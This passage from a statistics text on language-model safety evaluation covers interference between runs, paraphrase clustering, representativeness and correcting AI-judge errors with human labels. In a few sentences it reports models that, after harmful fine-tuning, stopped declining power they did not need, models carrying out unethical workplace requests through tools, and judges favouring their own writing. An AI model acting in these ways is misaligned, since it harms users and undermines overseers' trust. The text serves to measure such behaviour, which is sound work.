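The no-interference assumption fails most obviously with contagious diseases, an example given in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, because one person's vaccination can protect another. To allow for interference between prompts, we would have to write potential outcomes as $Y_i(w_1,\dots,w_n)$, so that the result for prompt $i$ depends on which version answered each of the $n$ prompts. With 2,000 prompts and two versions, each prompt would have $2^{2000}$ potential outcomes instead of two.

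Answering a prompt does not change a model's weights, so interference requires some other connection between runs. Deployed systems have several.

*Shared memory.* Some assistants save notes from a user's earlier conversations. If each conversation is randomly assigned a version, the old version may read a note about a request that the new version refused and become more cautious, while the new version may read that the old one complied and become less cautious. Suppose half of all conversations follow one handled by the other version, and in those conversations the notes lower the old version's rate of harmful responses from 10% to 7% and raise the new version's from 5% to 7%. The overall rates would be 8.5% and 6%, a measured fall of 2.5 points, but giving every user the new version would lower the rate by 5 points.

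A service may cache responses and reuse them when a similar prompt arrives. If both versions share a cache, and 10% of the responses recorded for each version came from the other, the measured fall would be 4 points instead of 5. This also breaks consistency, because the log records the wrong version for those responses. A cache that stores only the current version's intermediate calculations does not cause this problem.

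Agents that share an environment can affect each other's outcomes, because they may edit the same files, trade in the same market or talk to each other. If an agent running the old version deletes a file, an agent running the new version can no longer leak it. In Fukui's simulated groups of ten agents, an agent's behaviour could depend on whether the other nine had alignment instructions, so the group is the unit and the effect is a difference between groups.

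The evaluator can restore the assumption by isolating the runs. The evaluator starts each run with the same saved memory and a fresh copy of the environment, turns off the response cache or gives each version its own, and discards everything afterwards. Cartagena and Teixeira's agents worked with simulated tools that always returned the same data, so a forbidden call in one run could not change the data returned in another. Isolation is easy for the running example because each prompt is a separate request.

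Isolation can also hide part of a change's effect. A new version that refuses more often may leave notes that make later conversations safer, and a test that starts each conversation with an empty memory would miss this benefit. To include it, the developer can assign versions by user instead of by conversation, so that each user's memory comes from only one version. If agents share an environment, the developer can assign each environment to a single version. The number of users or environments then limits the precision, just as the number of training runs does for a training method.

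A developer can test for interference by varying the share of conversations that go to the new version, for example 10% in some weeks and 50% in others, in random order. If the old version's harmful rate changes with that share, the conversations are probably affecting each other.

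## Whether prompts are independent and represent actual use

Isolating the runs stops one prompt's result from affecting another's, but two results can still resemble each other because the prompts are similar. The theorems behind causal forests and double machine learning assume that each prompt is an independent draw from the target population. Evaluators rarely build test sets this way. They paraphrase or translate a question, put many requests into the same template, or use a language model to generate variants. Logs also contain related prompts, since a user who gets a refusal may reword and resend the request. Prompts that come from one source question form a *family*, and a system change that helps with one member often helps with the others.

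### How much information a family carries

Let $m$ be the number of paraphrases of each question, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the paired differences $D_i$ of two paraphrases of the same question. The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the average:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. If the 100 Hindi weapons prompts in the running example are 20 questions with five paraphrases each, and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 prompts are as informative as about 33 independent prompts.

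| Correlation within a question | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 6.6 |

Adding more paraphrases of each question soon stops helping. If the correlation between paraphrases of the same question is 0.5, 20 questions provide at most as much information as 40 independent prompts, however many paraphrases the evaluator adds.

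A correlation of 0.5 between paraphrases is high when each version gives only one response per prompt. Some questions draw harmful responses in every wording, but much of this similarity cancels when the evaluator subtracts one version's score from the other's. Prediction noise is unrelated between paraphrases, so if it makes up two thirds of the variance, the correlation cannot exceed one third. Averaging several responses to each prompt removes some of this noise and raises the correlation.

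Including translations of the same request makes some estimates less precise and others more precise. Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 500 requests in four languages each, with a correlation of 0.3 between translations. The standard error of the overall effect then rises from 0.7 to 0.9 points. The Hindi weapons prompts are still 100 different requests, so their standard error stays at 3.0 points. The standard error of the difference between the effects on Hindi and English weapons prompts falls from 4.2 to 3.5 points, because both groups contain the same requests.

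### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator does not need to know the correlation in advance. Miller, whose paper brought paired standard errors to language model evaluation, also introduced *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences. For paired differences, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\bar D)\Bigr)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the families and $\bar D$ is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them. If the members of a family move together, their deviations accumulate. If they are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

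Miller computed standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models with and without clustering. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the unclustered one. The 2,500 prompts therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent prompts. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for a single model's scores, and the ratio for the difference between two similar versions could be smaller.

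*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) accounts for families of paraphrases by resampling whole questions. The procedure draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the paraphrases of each one, recomputes the effect, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Kaplan used this procedure to measure whether fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed how two small open models behaved on unrelated questions. One set of 30 questions, each with six paraphrases written by a language model, tested whether the models declined resources or powers they did not need.

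The design effects in six comparisons ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. The lowest came from a comparison in which behaviour changed by 1.2 points, and the highest from one in which it changed by 42.9 points. A large effect usually varies from question to question, and paraphrases of a question share that variation, whereas differences near zero are mostly prediction noise. An evaluator should therefore calculate clustered standard errors separately for each comparison and each subgroup.

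Kaplan also compared pairs of samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The 95% intervals for these questions excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is the expected 5%. This is good evidence that the intervals account for prediction noise, but not that they account for families. When nothing has changed, the differences on two paraphrases are unrelated, so intervals that ignored families would have passed this test too.

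With 30 questions, the method could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that behaved well 95% of the time, and changes of about 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable behaviour.

The study also followed the procedure for testing a subgroup found in the data. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval that included zero, but the score for declining unneeded power fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that behaviour, and on those the score fell by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17.

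### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Honest splitting requires the errors in the estimation half to be unrelated to the choice of groups, and paraphrases of the same question break this condition. If the evaluator splits the prompts at random, most questions will have paraphrases in both halves. A group that appears to benefit from the change in the first half because it contains favourable questions will also appear to benefit in the second, since most of the same questions are there.

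The table shows how large the problem is in the running example when each of the 20 groups has its own 20 questions, each question has five paraphrases, and the correlation is 0.5. The true effect is −5 points in every group.

| How the evaluator uses the prompts | Expected estimate for the most favourable group (points) | Standard error of a group's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts choose and estimate | −14.6 | 5.1 |
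| Random halves of the prompts | −10.6 | 5.9 |
| Halves made of whole questions | −5 | 7.2 |

A random split removes less than half of the exaggeration. Assigning whole questions to one half or the other removes all of it, but without clustered standard errors, the 95% interval for the chosen group would still contain the true effect only about three quarters of the time.

Cross-fitting can fail in a similar way when a user rewords a question several times and a router sends every attempt to the same version of the system. An outcome model trained on four of the attempts can predict the fifth almost perfectly, even though the fifth is in a different fold. The doubly robust correction then almost disappears, as it does when a model has memorised the data. If a coin flip assigns the version separately for each prompt, this leak does not bias the average effect, but it still makes the outcome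 model look more accurate than it would be on new questions.

Keeping each family in one fold solves both problems. The evaluator can usually identify families from the records of how the test set was built, or can search for near-duplicates if there are no records. For logs, the evaluator should split the data by user. The same rule applies to pilot studies, for which Miller recommends drawing whole families instead of single prompts.

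*Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) adapts the forest by sampling whole families of prompts for each tree. A prompt counts as held out from a tree only if the tree's sample includes nothing from that prompt's family. The grf package does this when the evaluator supplies family labels through the `clusters` argument.

Athey and Wager compared causal forests that account for schools with forests that ignore them. Their data covered 10,391 students in 76 schools and was simulated from a real study of a programme that encourages students to see intelligence as something they can develop. When the forest ignored schools, the confidence interval for the average effect was about half as long, the predicted effects had almost six times as much variance, and a test found clear evidence that effects differed between students. When Athey and Wager trained the same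 kind of forest on four fifths of the schools and tested it on the rest, that evidence disappeared (t-statistic 0.06). The forest had learned which schools did well, and the recorded features could not predict this for new schools. Similarly, a forest trained on paraphrases can learn which questions do well without being able to predict this for new questions.

### When there are few families

Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few families. If the families are equal in size and their averages are roughly normal, an interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side of the estimate contains the true effect about 93% of the time with 20 families, 90% with 10 and 85% with 5. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the t-distribution and making a small correction to the variance fixes this under the same assumptions. When harmful responses are rare, one family may contain most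 of the prompts whose results changed, and then no multiplier is reliable.

Estimating effects with a causal forest takes many more distinct questions than estimating an average effect. If 2,000 prompts come from 40 questions, a forest with grf's default settings would give each tree about 20 questions, ten to choose the splits and ten to estimate the effects. That is too few to learn how effects vary with language, harm category and length, and only adding new questions would help.

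### When every prompt uses the same template

Clustering by question does not account for the effect of wording that all the questions share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge as random draws too. Their effects do not average out as the evaluator adds questions.

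Kaplan cites Messing as finding that the usual standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. The November 2026 version of Messing's paper puts the shortfall at 53% to 70% in its applications to safety and political ideology, so the corrected standard errors are 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. These figures measure the effect of ignoring variation between judges and wordings, not the effect of treating paraphrases as independent.

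More data can make the usual intervals less reliable. In simulations with responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

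Comparing two versions under the same template removes the part of the template's effect that they share, but the difference between the versions can still depend on the template. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work through a command line, using results for 17 models under six *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking, but after Messing allowed for differences between harnesses, the new intervals separated none.

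In the running example, suppose the safety instruction's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. If all 2,000 prompts use one template, the standard error of the estimated effect across templates in general is 2.1 points instead of 0.7. Spreading the same prompts over five templates would reduce it to 1.1.

### This prompt set or the prompts people send

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its announcement of this work, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

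The effect of a system change can likewise mean its effect on a fixed set of prompts or on similar prompts in general. For a fixed set, only prediction noise makes the estimate uncertain. If that noise accounts for two thirds of the variance, the standard error for the 100 Hindi weapons prompts is 2.4 points for the fixed set and 3.0 for similar prompts. With ten responses per prompt from each version, the standard errors fall to 0.8 and 1.9. The fixed set is the right target for checking whether an update has broken something on a standard list of prompts, but a claim about Hindi weapons requests in general needs the larger standard error.

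Even the wider interval applies only to prompts like those in the set. An evaluator may write Hindi requests as complete sentences in Devanagari script, while users type fragments in Latin script and spread a request over several messages. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech and so produces precise but incomplete estimates. Adding more prompts of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to actual use.

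Kaplan examined one such difference by having two AI judges rate how much each question looked like a test. The most test-like questions showed no less change than the others, which is mildly reassuring. But Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison, and all the questions were recognisably artificial.

Test settings must also match actual use. One of Kaplan's models, trained on data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful, scored only 1.2 points lower than a model trained on correct advice when both could reason before answering. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed most of the change, and some customers switch reasoning off to save money.

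### Reweighting the groups

If the test set contains every important kind of prompt in the wrong proportions, the evaluator can correct the average. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of group $g$ in actual use. Then

$$\hat\tau_{\text{use}}=\sum_g\pi_g\,\hat\tau_g,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_g\pi_g^2\,\mathrm{SE}_g^2}.$$

Suppose the instruction's effect is −8 points in English, −6 in Spanish, −2 in Hindi and −4 in Japanese, with 500 independent prompts in each language and the same noise as in the running example.

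| Share of English, Spanish, Hindi and Japanese | Average effect (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% (test set) | −5.0 | 0.7 |
| 80%, 10%, 5%, 5% | −7.3 | 1.1 |
| 20%, 5%, 70%, 5% | −3.5 | 1.0 |

The same instruction is twice as effective for the second mix of users as for the third. The weighted estimates are less precise because they depend heavily on one language. Reweighting doesn't change the effect in each language, so a developer who mainly cares about subgroup effects gains little from it. It also assumes that the test prompts in each language resemble real ones.

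Separate estimates for many small groups are noisy. *Multilevel regression and poststratification* pulls each group's estimate towards those of similar groups, then weights the adjusted estimates by each group's share of the population. *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2021) applies this method to simulated school data, with subgroups as small as 1.3% of the population.

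Weighting cannot estimate the effect on a group that is absent from the test set, because there are no results to weight. Suppose a tenth of real requests are in Bengali, the set contains none, and the effect on all other requests is −5 points. The overall effect could lie anywhere between −14.5 and +5.5 points. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the instruction reduces harm on average, because it would have to raise the harmful rate on Bengali requests by 45 points to cancel its benefit elsewhere. But the evaluation provides no direct evidence about its effect on requests in Bengali.

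Software may not reveal that the test set lacks a kind of prompt that users send. If the test set has no Bengali prompts, a tree that splits on whether a prompt is in Hindi would group a Bengali prompt with the English ones, and the forest would still return an estimate and an interval. To find such gaps, the evaluator can train a classifier to distinguish test prompts from a sample of logged ones. Logged prompts that the classifier labels as logged with near certainty probably belong to kinds missing from the test set, and the evaluator can then add prompts of those kinds.

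### Which features can define a subgroup

Embeddings have too many dimensions for the forest theorems to be useful, and families of related prompts make this worse. Paraphrases of one question have similar embeddings, so a forest can keep splitting until a leaf contains mostly those paraphrases. The ten prompts in a leaf may be versions of only two questions, so when features come from embeddings, the evaluator should count the families in each leaf as well as the prompts.

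A short list of meaningful features is usually better than an embedding. The list might include language, script, harm category, length and whether the prompt presents its request as fiction. A language model can label these features if it sees only the prompt. An evaluator who finds a worrying group can write new prompts that fit its definition, which is hard to do for a region of embedding space.

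Features of the response cannot define a subgroup, because the system change affects them. Suppose all harmful responses are long, and the instruction turns many long, safe explanations into short refusals. Among 100 prompts, the results might be:

| | Old version | New version | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long responses | 10 harmful out of 50 (20%) | 5 harmful out of 20 (25%) | +5 |
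| Short responses | 0 harmful out of 50 | 0 harmful out of 80 | 0 |
| All responses | 10 harmful out of 100 | 5 harmful out of 100 | −5 |

The instruction halves the harmful rate but appears to make long responses more dangerous. The long responses from the two versions come from different prompts, so comparing them does not measure an effect. Real subgroup effects would average to the overall effect, but 0 and +5 cannot average to −5. The same problem arises when grouping prompts by the length of the model's reasoning, its use of tools or anything the user does after the response.

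The old version's behaviour is a partial exception. An evaluator may want to know whether the instruction helps most on prompts that were already risky, and could group the prompts by whether the old version's response was harmful. The result depends on which response defines the groups. In the version of the running example where one prompt in six is risky:

| Old version's response | Effect if the same response also measures the effect (points) | Effect if a separate response defines the groups (points) |
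|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −70 | −30 |
| Safe | +2.2 | −2.2 |

The first column of effects is misleading. A prompt whose old response was harmful can only stay the same or improve, and one whose old response was safe can only stay the same or get worse, so the instruction wrongly appears to backfire on safe prompts. The second column gives the true average effects for the two groups. To study prompts that were already risky, the evaluator should collect an extra response from the old version and use it only to define the groups.

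## Errors in measuring the safety outcome

The calculations so far have treated every score as correct, but the judge, usually another language model, is sometimes wrong. Honest splitting and orthogonal scores do not correct these errors. If the judge misses a third of the harmful responses in Hindi, it misses them in both halves of an honest split and in every fold used for cross-fitting. The confidence interval may then have perfect coverage for the effect on the judge's verdicts but fail to cover the effect on harm.

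### When the judge is equally accurate for both versions

Two numbers describe a judge of yes/no outcomes. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true harmful rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$\tilde p=\mathrm{Se}\,p+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)=(1-\mathrm{Sp})+(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)\,p.$$

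If both numbers are the same for the old and new versions, the constant cancels when we subtract one rate from the other:

$$\tilde p_1-\tilde p_0=(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(p_1-p_0).$$

The measured effect is the true effect multiplied by Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the same result and notes that the measured effect has the same sign as the true effect as long as the index is positive.

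This error is fairly harmless for an overall average because it only makes the effect look smaller, but it can distort comparisons between subgroups. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 95% in every language, but a sensitivity of 95% in English and 65% in Hindi. The measured effect is then the true effect multiplied by 0.9 in English and by 0.6 in Hindi.

| | Old version flagged | New version flagged | Measured effect (points) | True effect (points) |
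|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.0% | 9.5% | −4.5 | −5 |
| Hindi | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 | −5 |

The instruction appears to work 1.5 points better in English, although it works equally well in both languages. A larger evaluation is more likely to report this false difference. With 500 prompts per language, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so noise would usually hide the false difference. With 11,000 prompts per language, the evaluator would find it statistically significant 80% of the time.

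The usual check on a judge is how often it agrees with people, but this check would barely reveal the problem. For the new version, the judge agrees with the truth on 95% of English responses and 93.5% of Hindi ones. These figures are close because only one response in 20 is harmful, so missing a third of the harmful ones lowers agreement only slightly.

Judge errors also add noise. Even with the better English judge, detecting the effect in one group with 80% probability takes about 640 prompts instead of 275, if its errors on the two responses to a prompt are independent.

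Some evidence suggests that judges are less accurate in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of responses in most languages, but performed notably worse and more variably in Igbo. After a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in ten languages, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a judge is promising as a baseline but that people still need to check its verdicts, especially for subtle harms. Researchers often don't check a judge's reliability in each language separately. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes several multilingual studies that give only one reliability figure for all languages combined.

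*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would use software tools to carry out unethical workplace requests in five languages. One of its main findings is that models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English. A native speaker checked the judge's labels on 83 Portuguese cases, but nobody checked any in Hindi or Mandarin. The finding also appears in a count of the tool calls that could change something, which requires no judge. This count is cruder because it includes calls that report the request to a compliance office, but counting is a useful check wherever the outcome allows it.

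### When the system change affects the judge

A system change can alter the style of responses as well as their content, and the judge may react to the style. Let $\mathrm{Se}_w$ and $f_w$ be the sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for version $w$. The measured effect becomes

$$\tilde p_1-\tilde p_0=(\mathrm{Se}_0-f_0)(p_1-p_0)+(\mathrm{Se}_1-\mathrm{Se}_0)\,p_1+(f_1-f_0)(1-p_1).$$

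The last two terms do not depend on the true effect. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful under either version, but the instruction makes the model's safe answers more formal, which lowers the judge's false-positive rate from 10% to 5%. The evaluator would measure a fall in harm of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or 4.75 percentage points, which is almost the whole effect in the running example. If the style changes only in English, a causal forest would show a false subgroup effect, and the effect would appear again on fresh prompts scored by the same judge.

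False positives matter more than missed harms here because 95% of responses are safe. A 5-point drop in the false-positive rate would change the result by 4.75 points, while a 5-point drop in sensitivity would change it by a quarter of a point.

The reverse holds when the outcome is common. Schultzberg gives the example of a support agent whose answers are good 65% of the time. The judge correctly labels 90% of good answers from the old version but only 87% from the new one, so a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. One known cause is that models tend to rate their own writing more highly, which could matter if the judge is closely related to one of the versions.

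A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors differ between the treated and control groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which the true effect on side effects, measured as a regression coefficient, is 1.0. An annotator who makes random errors shrinks the estimate to 0.62. One who misses side effects only in the treated group shrinks it to 0.37, and one who misses them only in the control group raises it to 1.43. The random annotator scores worse than the other two on the usual measures of accuracy but gives the estimate closest to the true effect.

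### How much depends on the judge's instructions

Error rates also depend on how the evaluator words the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected responses from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score them under 12 prompts that used the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in the response separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

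| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The responses were identical each time, so the judge alone accounts for these ranges. Most of the variation came from wording. For DeepSeek, prompts with the same structure and the same role differed by up to 20.1 points.

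The problem remains even when both versions are scored with the same judge prompt, because the choice of prompt shifts some models' scores much more than others'. If we treat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek as two versions of a system, the difference between them ranges from 10 to 32 points depending on the prompt. GLM-5 scores 7.2 points more harmful than Claude Sonnet under one prompt and 1.8 points less harmful under another. Two versions of the same model would usually be more alike than these pairs, so the judge's errors should cancel better, but a change that alters how the model refuses could still shift those errors.

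The sensitivity also varied by type of harm. The harmful rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright, where people may reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation, and by 3 to 5 points for cybercrime, misinformation, chemical and biological weapons, and illegal activities. An apparent subgroup effect on copyright prompts is therefore especially suspect. For harassment, the judge found no harmful responses under any judge prompt, so the lack of variation is little evidence that it is reliable there. Zhang had no human labels and so could not determine which of the 12 judge prompts is most accurate.

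### Correcting the verdicts with human labels

If people label a random sample of the responses, the evaluator can measure the judge's error and subtract it. *Prediction-powered inference* does this without a model of how the judge goes wrong. Let $D_i$ be the difference between the versions on prompt $i$ according to people, and $\tilde D_i$ the difference according to the judge. In group $G$, people label both responses to $m$ randomly chosen prompts, and the judge alone scores the other $n$. The estimate is

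$$\hat\tau_G=\frac1n\sum_{\text{judge only}}\tilde D_i\;+\;\frac1m\sum_{\text{labelled}}\bigl(D_i-\tilde D_i\bigr).$$

The first term is the judge's answer, and the second is its average error on the labelled prompts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that such an estimate of an average is unbiased for every $n$ and $m$, however bad the judge is. A bad judge makes it noisier, possibly noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this loss by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

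$$\hat\tau_G(\lambda)=\frac1m\sum_{\text{labelled}}D_i+\lambda\left[\frac1n\sum_{\text{judge only}}\tilde D_i-\frac1m\sum_{\text{labelled}}\tilde D_i\right].$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the previous formula, and setting $\lambda=0$ leaves out the judge. The best $\lambda$ is small when the judge's differences are only weakly related to the human ones.

Chen and colleagues also connect these methods to the theory of missing data, which suggests a more flexible version. It is the doubly robust score again, with missing labels in place of missing responses:

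$$\psi_i=\hat\mu_i+\frac{R_i}{q_i}\,(D_i-\hat\mu_i).$$

Here $R_i=1$ if people labelled prompt $i$, $q_i$ is the probability that prompt $i$ is selected for labelling, and $\hat\mu_i$ is a cross-fitted prediction of $D_i$ from the judge's verdicts and the prompt's features. The evaluator knows $q_i$ because they set it, so the average of $\psi_i$ over a fixed group is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. People can label a larger share of the prompts on which the judge flagged a response, as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. The evaluator can also fit an honest regression forest to $\psi_i$ instead of $D_i$.

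Bonás and colleagues used a simple form of this weighting. They had chosen their 83 cases to include enough of each of the judge's four labels, so they weighted the human labels by how often the judge used each label in the full data. Among tool calls with real content, the estimated share that was harmful fell from 94.8% to 82.5%, with an interval from 69% to 93%. This assumes that the judge makes similar errors in Portuguese and the other four languages.

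All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people also make mistakes. Vij and colleagues found that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again. Hiding which version produced each response helps keep annotators' expectations from adding another error that differs between versions.

### Why each group and each version needs its own labels

Labels are expensive, and it is tempting to measure the judge's error once and apply the same correction everywhere. That can fix the average effect and leave the false subgroup difference exactly as it was. In the example with English and Hindi, the expected estimates are:

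| Source of the correction | English (points) | Hindi (points) | Apparent difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.5 | −3.0 | 1.5 |
| English labels only | −5.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| Equal numbers of both, pooled | −5.75 | −4.25 | 1.5 |
| Separate labels for each language | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |

The pooled correction adds the same amount to both languages, so it corrects their average but leaves the gap between them unchanged. Similarly, if people label only the old version's responses and the evaluator subtracts that version's error from both rates, the spurious 4.75-point fall caused by the change in style remains.

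Another popular correction can make matters worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a labelled set and solves the earlier formula for the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\tilde p+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. With it, an evaluator who knows a judge's error rates could reuse them for every new system, but the division magnifies any mistake in those rates. In the style example, with a sensitivity of 95%, applying the old version's error rates to both versions increases the spurious fall from 4.75 points to 5.6 and gives the new version an estimated harmful rate below zero.

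*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of judge error on real data. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at marking Qwen's answers (Youden's index 0.38) and almost useless at marking Gemma's (0.09).

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
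| Judge's verdicts as they are | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ clearly gave the right direction for the difference, and even its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting any correction. For subgroup effects, the evaluator would need these figures for each group. The figures can reveal a problem, but a correction can still fail when they don't. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in the index included zero, yet using the same error rates for both models still made two almost equally accurate models appear clearly different.

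### How far a few human labels go

Many researchers check that the judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this practice in simulations. For five-point ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a judge's remaining bias looks like a clear effect when there is little random error. For yes/no scores, better agreement reduced the risk, but a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

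Arawjo also gives an example in which the judge's errors create a false subgroup difference. Six models graded 860 real student essays on four topics, and their average score served as the judge. A test on these scores found clear differences between topics (p = 0.0002), but the grades from trained raters showed none (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. With 30 human labels per topic, prediction-powered inference gave a p-value of 0.31. Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected analysis found a false difference 3.7% of the time.

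The correction can also reveal an effect masked by the judge's bias. In a simulated example with 60 test items, new writing rules improved a system's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge gave longer answers higher scores, so the raw scores showed no change. With 15 items labelled under both conditions, the corrected estimate showed an improvement of 1.4 points.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies these corrections but does not report them with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition. In a paired design, people must label the same items under both versions. The labels must also be separate from any examples used to tune the judge, for the same reason that honest splitting uses separate data to choose groups and to estimate effects.

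How much the judge adds depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. If people label $m$ of $N$ prompts, the result is about as precise as one from

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)}$$

human-labelled prompts. Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and giving up on the judge below 0.2. These thresholds are hard to meet when the outcome is a paired difference and harm is rare. For one group of 100 prompts in the running example:

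| Scores used | $\rho^2$ | Equivalent human-labelled prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labelled prompts, no judge | – | 30 | 5.4 |
| 30 labelled prompts and the Hindi judge | 0.21 | 35 | 5.0 |
| 30 labelled prompts and the English judge | 0.43 | 43 | 4.5 |
| 100 labelled prompts | – | 100 | 3.0 |

The English judge scores 95% of responses correctly but barely passes. No matter how many extra prompts it scores, adding those scores to 30 labelled prompts is at most as informative as having about 52 labelled prompts.

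Thirty labels may also be too few to reveal the judge's mistakes. The Hindi judge misses 35% of harmful responses, but only 5% of the new version's responses are harmful, so there is a 59% chance that 30 labelled responses from that version would include none of the missed ones. The correction would then leave out the error that causes the false language difference. The corrected estimate is still unbiased over many samples, but its interval will be unreliable in a sample like this. If the judge agrees with every label, the software treats it as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per condition, one in each direction.

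In the running example, labelling 30 prompts in each of 20 groups would take 1,200 response labels. The same number would cover every response in six groups. If the evaluator can say in advance which six matter most, labelling those in full seems better, because the standard error in each would be 3.0 points instead of 4.5 or more, and the estimates would not rely on the judge.

### Percentage points or ratios

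Even with perfect labels, whether an effect differs between groups can depend on how we express it. Suppose the instruction changes the harmful rate in four groups as follows:

| Group | Old version | New version | Difference (points) | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0.50 |
| B | 10% | 5% | −5 | 0.50 |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 20% | 15% | −5 | 0.75 |

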